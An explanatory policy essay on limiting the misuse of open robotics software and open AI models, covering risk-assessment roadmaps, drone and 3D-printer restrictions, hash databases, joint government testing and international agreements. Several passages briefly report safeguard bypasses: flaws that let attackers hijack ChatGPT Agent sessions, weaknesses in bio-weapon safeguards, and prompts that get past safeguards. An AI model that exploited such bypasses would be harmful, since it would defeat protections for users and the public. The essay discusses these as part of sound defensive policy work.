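Righetti, a roboticist, and Boulanin, an arms-control researcher, want robotics to stay open. They write in IEEE Spectrum that losing open platforms like GitHub and the Robot Operating System would be devastating. But they object that roboticists publish with almost no guidance on misuse, whereas the preprint servers for biology and medicine screen papers for dangerous material. They propose a four-part roadmap.

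Education comes first because most technical universities do not teach students how others could misuse their work. Righetti and Boulanin propose teaching this in ordinary robotics courses, for instance when a class designs a system for a particular use.

Righetti and Boulanin would also reward researchers for assessing risk. Funders could require an assessment, journals could treat a good one as a publishable contribution, and professional societies could give prizes. One simple method multiplies likelihood by severity, each on a scale from 1 to 3. An open surgical robot might score 1 for likelihood and 2 for severity, for a risk score of 2, while drone flight software might score 3 for each, for a risk score of 9. Under their scheme, a 9 means that drastic action is needed to reduce or avoid the risk. These scores are illustrative, but they do rank flight software as riskier because it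 is easier to misuse directly and on a larger scale.

The third part is moderating high-risk material. Conferences could screen papers, and repositories could ask people to prove their identity and state their purpose before downloading certain code, much as DNA suppliers do with their customers. A committee would record actual cases of misuse so that the rules are based on evidence.

Finally, roboticists would agree on which uses are unacceptable and prohibit them in licences or terms of use. Righetti and Boulanin admit that agreement will be difficult, as it has been for governments discussing autonomous weapons.

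The roadmap would affect future software more than existing software. Screening cannot restrict access to Betaflight, because thousands of people already have it. It could affect the first release of a program that coordinates a swarm or recognises targets without a pilot, if its developers judged the risk before publishing. The results would depend heavily on who judges that risk. Researchers who depend on publications have a reason to give their own work a low risk score, and Righetti and Boulanin worry that companies or governments could use the gates as an excuse to keep research secret. Recording misuse is the easiest proposal to defend because it requires few resources, restricts nobody, and would help replace the guesses in estimates like the one above.

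### The comparison with 3D printers

Some American politicians want a similar restriction in 3D printers. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring printers sold in the state to include software that blocks the printing of gun parts, and legislators in California and Washington State introduced bills with the same aim. These proposals would regulate the printers, whereas the court disputes over gun-printing files were about publishing the files.

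The software would compare each design with a library of known gun parts and refuse close matches. Colour photocopiers already do something like this with banknotes, but a banknote has a fixed design that its issuer wants machines to recognise. Gun parts vary, and many resemble ordinary brackets and tubes. Designers can also change a part's shape without changing its function.

Software that blocks 3D printers from making gun parts could easily produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose that one print in 10,000 is a gun part, and that the software blocks 90 per cent of those but also 0.5 per cent of everything else. In a million prints, it would block 90 gun parts and about 5,000 harmless objects, so about 98 per cent of the blocked prints would be harmless. Geofencing a drone is much easier, because the software only has to compare the drone's position with a boundary.

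Software restrictions on 3D printers share the larger weakness of those on drones, because many printers run open-source firmware and hobbyists build them from standard parts. A restriction might stop a teenager with a new printer from a shop from making a gun, but probably not someone who chose the equipment for that purpose.

### What restrictions cost lawful users

Software that keeps drones from flying near airports can also stop a rescue team from searching a flooded town nearby, even if air traffic control has given permission. The team then needs an unlocking code, possibly in a place with no mobile signal, and a delay of minutes can endanger someone in cold water. A manufacturer can reduce the problem by lifting the limits in advance for emergency services it has checked, and by issuing codes that work offline, but this makes stolen drones and leaked codes more valuable.

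Remote ID can endanger pilots by revealing where they are. DJI used to sell a receiver that showed where its drones and their operators were, and in 2022 Ukrainian officials complained that Russian forces could use it to find Ukrainian pilots. In peacetime the same kind of broadcast could lead an angry passer-by to someone filming a protest. Regulators can limit who sees the pilot's name, but anyone looking for the pilot mainly needs the location.

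Russell's kill switches carry a different risk. If a company can disable its drones remotely, so can anyone who breaks into its systems, and an attack on one manufacturer might ground the drones that fire services use in several countries. A switch that works only at close range would be safer, though less useful against a distant attacker. Righetti and Boulanin note that most users of the Robot Operating System admit to spending too little on cybersecurity, which makes it riskier to give anyone remote control over other people's machines.

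Signed firmware makes it harder for farmers to repair a drone after the manufacturer stops supporting it, and for researchers to test new flight software. Regulators could let manufacturers sell unlocked versions to vetted laboratories, or require them to unlock old models when support ends. Either exception would put more unrestricted drones on the second-hand market.

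## How governments and companies can work together

AI companies and governments depend on each other because each has information and powers that the other lacks. A company that runs a model sees what its users ask for and can close their accounts. A government has intelligence about criminals and terrorists, and it can search homes, compel companies to hand over evidence and make arrests. Drone makers and the police are in a similar position. A drone maker can build limits into its products but does not know which of its customers the police are watching, while the police may know that but not what the drone's software can do.

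In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money to keep it private. Anthropic closed the accounts and passed technical details to other organisations, but only a police force could arrest the culprit. Knowledge about an open model is more scattered among companies. The developer knows how it trained the model, the repository can count downloads, and each inference provider sees only its own customers.

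Much of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous question about nuclear weapons is classified, so governments have it and companies generally do not. Anthropic therefore worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, on a filter that separates such questions from harmless ones about reactors or medicine. In early tests the filter was right about 96 per cent of the time. An inference provider could use a similar filter with an open model it hosts.

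Özcan and colleagues divide the work on open models among three groups. Developers, funders and open-source communities build the models and make them available. Safety institutes and outside experts evaluate them and set standards, and governments and security agencies enforce the rules. Most existing cooperation is between large developers and safety institutes, and open-source communities have little part in it.

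### Joint testing

In joint testing, a developer gives early access to a model to government specialists, who report their findings to the developer. The main partners are CAISI and AISI, the American and British government institutes, which agreed to work together in April 2024. They have tested closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and CAISI has also reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

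OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons.

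OpenAI could act on these findings at any time, but the developer of an open model needs them before it publishes the weights. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they published their assessment four days before Moonshot released the weights, which left little time to change anything. A better arrangement would give the testers several weeks, let them remove the safeguards, and leave the developer time to respond. A developer worried about leaks could have the testers work on its own computers, but the developer might then see the testers' questions, some of which could be secret.

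CAISI's agreements concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. Planning a shooting falls outside these areas, but Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark partly covers it. Ten members, including the European Union, formed a wider network of government institutes in November 2024 and have tried testing models in several languages. This matters because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hausa or Arabic. China was not among the founders, although its developers publish most of the strongest open models.

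### Sharing information about threats

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, attempts to misuse them, and capabilities that could endanger the public. For example, if one company discovers a prompt that gets past its safeguards, the others can check their own models before criminals try it on them.

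The Forum has published very little about what its members exchange, so outsiders cannot tell whether a warning has ever stopped an attack. Its membership also suits closed models better than open ones, since the six companies did not include a Chinese developer or a repository devoted to open models. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large cloud businesses that offer open models, so they could share what they learn about attackers who use those services.

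Companies often lack the expertise to judge what they find. A moderator may not recognise the emblem of an armed group in the Sahel, and a small company cannot hire a specialist for every region. Tech Against Terrorism, which began with support from the United Nations, provides some of this knowledge. Its staff look for terrorist material online, check that it comes from a group that governments list as terrorist, and alert the website that hosts it. The Canadian government paid for the alert system, which sent about 11,000 alerts in its first year. More than nine in ten of the flagged items went offline.

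Specialists could look for versions of models that people advertise to extremists, and explain the danger to the repositories that host them. Sometimes specialists need a government's permission to help. In Britain, making a sexual image of a child is a crime even if the purpose is to test a model, so in November 2025 the government proposed letting approved organisations check whether models could produce such images.

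### The database of terrorist images and videos

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes, or file fingerprints, of terrorist images and videos. The same companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and it now runs the database for a larger membership.

When a member finds a terrorist video, it computes the hash and adds it to the database with a label describing the content, but does not share the video itself. Other members compare new uploads with the database, and each decides under its own rules whether to remove a match. By 2020 the database held about 300,000 hashes.

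Because any edit changes an ordinary hash, members also use perceptual hashes, which change little if the edited picture looks almost the same as the original. One method, PDQ, shrinks a picture, ignores its colours and reduces it to 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of these digits on average. If the digits are independent, the standard deviation is 8 (√(256 × 0.5 × 0.5)). Facebook, which developed PDQ, recommends treating two pictures as a match if they differ in 31 digits or fewer. That is about twelve standard deviations below the average, so unrelated pictures should almost never match.

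The system came under severe strain in March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Other people cropped, edited and re-recorded the video to get it past the filters. GIFCT's members shared hashes for more than 800 visibly different versions. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of those during upload, so up to 300,000 reached the site before it removed them.

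Nobody outside GIFCT can say how often the database is wrong, because independent researchers cannot inspect the files behind the hashes. Members can record that they disagree with an entry. If 1 per cent of 300,000 entries were wrong, 3,000 lawful items could disappear from every site that removed matches automatically. Meta, Facebook's parent company, once included a cartoon criticising the Colombian police in a separate system that it runs for its own sites. Of the 215 people who appealed against the cartoon's removal, 98 per cent won, but Meta left it in the system until its Oversight Board took up the case.

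The database also covered Islamist groups much better than the far right, because members at first concentrated on groups on a UN sanctions list. GIFCT later broadened its rules, partly because of the Christchurch attack.

Repositories could copy part of this system. Hugging Face already records an exact hash for each large file, so with almost no extra work it could recognise an unaltered copy of a model that another site had banned. A shared list of banned models' hashes might have caught many of the 5,000 AI models of celebrities that users moved from Civitai to Hugging Face in 2025, but not altered versions.

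Looser matching works much less well for models than for videos. A cropped video of a massacre still shows the massacre, so a close resemblance is good evidence that it breaks the same rule. But two models can have almost identical weights and behave very differently. A hospital's fine-tuned version and a criminal's version with the safeguards removed may both closely resemble the original, so a match can help identify which model a version came from, but not whether it is dangerous. Repositories should therefore limit automatic removal to exact copies of files that a person has reviewed. For a near match, they could test how often the model refuses harmful requests and have someone examine the result.

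### Projects with no company behind them

Moonshot has an office and lawyers, so a government knows whom to contact about a danger. An open flight-control project may consist of volunteers in many countries, some of them using pseudonyms, and no one can sign an agreement for all of them. Some large projects have a foundation that manages their money and trademarks, such as the Dronecode Foundation for PX4 and the Open Source Robotics Foundation for the Robot Operating System. A foundation can receive warnings and publish a policy, but it usually cannot order volunteers to write or remove code.

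European law offers a way to give such organisations limited duties. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, created a category called the "open-source software steward" for organisations that give lasting support to open software intended for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain flaws that attackers are exploiting, but regulators cannot fine them. People who only contribute code do not have these duties. The Act deals with flaws in software, but someone can misuse an autopilot that works perfectly. Governments could still extend the idea by asking stewards to name a contact for reports of misuse.

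Governments would need to be careful about what they told their contacts at open-source projects. In 2024 a programmer discovered that someone using a false identity had spent about two years helping the volunteer who maintained XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and had then hidden a back door in it. A government that sent secret intelligence to every trusted contributor would eventually send some to a person like that. Governments could more safely describe the misuse in general terms and leave out how they learned of it.

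Even without a foundation, maintainers could accept reports of misuse at the address most large projects already have for reporting security flaws. They could also keep a public record of confirmed cases and discuss risky features before adding them. For instance, the maintainers of an autopilot might decide to leave target recognition to separate projects. A skilled programmer could still add it, but an armed group would have to do more of the work itself.

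Repositories can do more because they have paid staff. They could give specialists a fast way to report dangerous files and tell one another when they remove one. They could also consult the original developers, who are best placed to understand what an altered version can do. The Center for Data Innovation's *Enhancing International Collaboration To Improve Open-Source AI Safety and Security* (2024) calls for consistent procedures for reporting AI incidents across countries. Volunteers would benefit most, because they could hardly fill in a different form for every country where their project is used.

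### The United States and China

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought American and Chinese experts together for unofficial talks since 2019. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays from these talks, Kyle Chan of Brookings makes three proposals. The two countries could agree on safety guidelines, so that attackers could not choose models from the country with weaker safeguards. They could share information about people who try to misuse models. And they could set up an emergency channel, which would help if a group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other.

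The guidelines would do little about open models if they covered only what a model should refuse. Sharing information about attackers would be more useful, but each government would want to protect its sources. The two governments also disagree about who is a terrorist, and an American company would have good reason not to hand over data about someone the US government considers a dissident.

Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors, thinks cooperation is feasible if it deals with specific dangers, proceeds in small steps and does not hold back poorer countries' development. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's proposals but doubts they will be enough. He notes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms-control agreements easier to verify.

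Official talks between the US and China have moved slowly. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The Chinese announcement gave no details of what the talks would cover, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Semafor reported that American opinion was divided and that some critics worried a dialogue could backfire.

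Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue and create a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in November he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination on AI safety, while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

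Non-state actors seem to have become less prominent in these talks since May. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the November meeting, mentions safety risks and human control of AI but not misuse by criminals or terrorists. It says that joint work against telephone and online fraud has produced good results, which suggests the two governments can cooperate against criminals who harm both.

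Neither government has said publicly who will staff the incident channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent described the channel as a way for each country to report serious incidents involving its own models. That works for a closed model. But if a gang in Europe attacked a hospital with a Chinese open model that someone in a third country had altered, the Chinese developer might not know, and neither government would clearly have a duty to tell the other.

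*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical methods that leaves out export controls and open-source policy. Leaving out these disputes would make the talks more likely to survive, but it would keep the two governments from agreeing on when a model is too dangerous to publish. MacCarthy's idea of bargaining with access to the American market would also need a broader negotiation. In the narrower talks, the governments could still compare methods for testing models that lack safeguards, which would help both whatever each decided about publication.

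### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists ten companies that also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-profit organisations joined them, and others can still sign. The text, in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

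The AI firms that signed Macron's Paris Call promise outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents, and ways of shutting systems down. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). President Macron had wanted more. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports that he said participants in the Paris talks backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts, and accountability for developers.

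For open models, Hugging Face's signature is probably the most valuable, because the site could warn other repositories and inference providers about a dangerous version. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which also signed, publish the weights of some of their models. But the signatories do not include the United States, China, Britain, Google, Meta or any of the leading Chinese developers. The promise to build shutdown mechanisms also has little effect on published models.

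### The United Nations and Resolution 1540

In August 2025, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) began a project on the spread of AI to malicious groups. UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that policymakers have often reduced the problem to armed groups acquiring autonomous weapons. The project's first phase covers two cases: people adapting commercial drones and other unmanned vehicles for combat, and people misusing language models, including open-source ones. UNIDIR separates the two because they depend on different combinations of computing power, data, skill and money. In the second phase, planned for 2026, researchers were to examine whether existing arms-control rules could help. Lopez Conte wrote for UNIDIR on 17 November 2026 that policy had yet to keep pace with innovation (*Open-source AI and its implications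 for international security*).

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 is a possible model. The Council adopted it in 2004, soon after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network was exposed for selling nuclear technology. It requires every country to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries must also guard related materials and control their export. A committee collects reports on what each country has done and matches countries that need help with those that offer it.

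The resolution already covers someone who uses an open model to make a biological weapon, because it applies whatever tools the person uses. A similar resolution on AI could require countries to outlaw knowingly adapting or supplying a model for terrorism, appoint a contact for urgent warnings, and set minimum duties for repositories and inference providers. These measures would not require anyone to recall published weights. The AI resolution could also help countries without their own institute test models or train investigators.

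Copying Resolution 1540 would be difficult for two reasons. Countries broadly agree on what a chemical weapon is and have lists of the materials used to make one, but they have no agreed definition of a dangerous model. Inspectors also cannot count the copies of a file the way they can weigh uranium and lock it in a vault.

More than 180 countries have reported to the Resolution 1540 committee at least once, but many have carried out only some of their obligations, and the committee cannot punish them. The United States could also veto a new resolution, and its consent looks unlikely for now after Trump's remarks in Shenzhen. Interested governments could still adopt the same measures in their own laws and invite others to join.

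### Objections

Critics of voluntary cooperation object that companies can break their promises without penalty. The French safety group CeSIA complains that the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) also concludes that companies cannot solve the problem by regulating themselves, because a careful company bears costs that its competitors avoid. It calls for governments to coordinate minimum standards. Supporters can reply that voluntary schemes let legislators see which methods work before making them compulsory, which is a fair reply if legislators eventually act. Until then, governments and large companies could refuse to buy from developers that break their commitments.

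Secrecy is harder to avoid because publishing a weakness before anyone has repaired it would help attackers, and naming a suspect could ruin an investigation or an innocent person's life. But the Frontier Model Forum could publish how many warnings it handles and how quickly members respond without revealing what the warnings contain. GIFCT could let an independent auditor examine a random sample of its entries. If a sample of 1,000 entries contained 20 mistakes, the auditor could estimate an error rate of 2 per cent, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points.

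Large firms may also use cooperation to write rules that suit themselves. Boulanin and colleagues consulted more than 200 experts over several years. Small and medium-sized companies told them that dual use was rarely a top priority and that they felt much less equipped to deal with it than the major AI companies. Most of the free guidance is in English. A standard that requires a large safety department could therefore drive out small open developers without making models safer. Public testing facilities would reduce the cost. Standards bodies could reserve votes for small companies and open-source foundations, and should publish who funds them.

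Competition law limits what rival companies may agree with one another. American regulators said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. An agreement to delay open releases or boycott a particular provider would be much riskier, even if the motive was safety. Companies can reduce the risk by having a neutral organisation handle the exchange of information and letting each company decide how to respond. If society wants companies to delay releases together, a government should order the delay.

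When companies share warnings about users, one company's mistaken suspicion might lead all the others to suspect a lawful user too. A security researcher who asks a model to attack a test network can look just like a criminal. Companies could share an attacker's method but withhold the person's name and messages unless there is an immediate threat to life. The police could obtain those details with a warrant. People who lose an account because of a shared warning should be able to find out why and appeal, although investigators may need to delay telling them.

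A voluntary body cannot make a Chinese developer, a careless inference provider or a site like CivArchive join, so the most dangerous supplier may stay out. Members can still test an absent developer's published models, warn their own customers about them and refuse to host the worst altered versions. These measures help less against a group with its own servers. An arrangement that covered most downloads but missed the provider criminals preferred would be less effective than its coverage suggested.

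### What to publish

Few of these organisations publish enough for outsiders to judge whether cooperation works. The following figures would help:

| Form of cooperation | What to publish | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Share of leading open models tested without safeguards before release, and days left for the developer to respond | Developers change or postpone releases because of the results |
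| Threat sharing | Number of warnings and each member's response time | Methods that worked at one company soon fail at the others |
| Shared lists of files | Number of entries, audited error rate and successful appeals | Fewer banned files reappear, and few lawful ones disappear |
| Incident channels | Number of alerts and practice drills, and time taken to reply | The other side replies within an agreed time |
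| Membership | Share of downloads and hosted use that members account for | Members cover the suppliers that attackers actually use |

Planned tests would be more informative than the total number of warnings, which could rise because members were sharing more or because criminals were attacking more. Auditors could make 100 altered copies of a harmless model, arrange for repositories to treat the original as banned, and upload the copies without notice. If repository staff found 60 within a day, the detection rate would be 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The auditors could also upload 100 lawful fine-tuned models at the same time and count how many the repositories wrongly removed.
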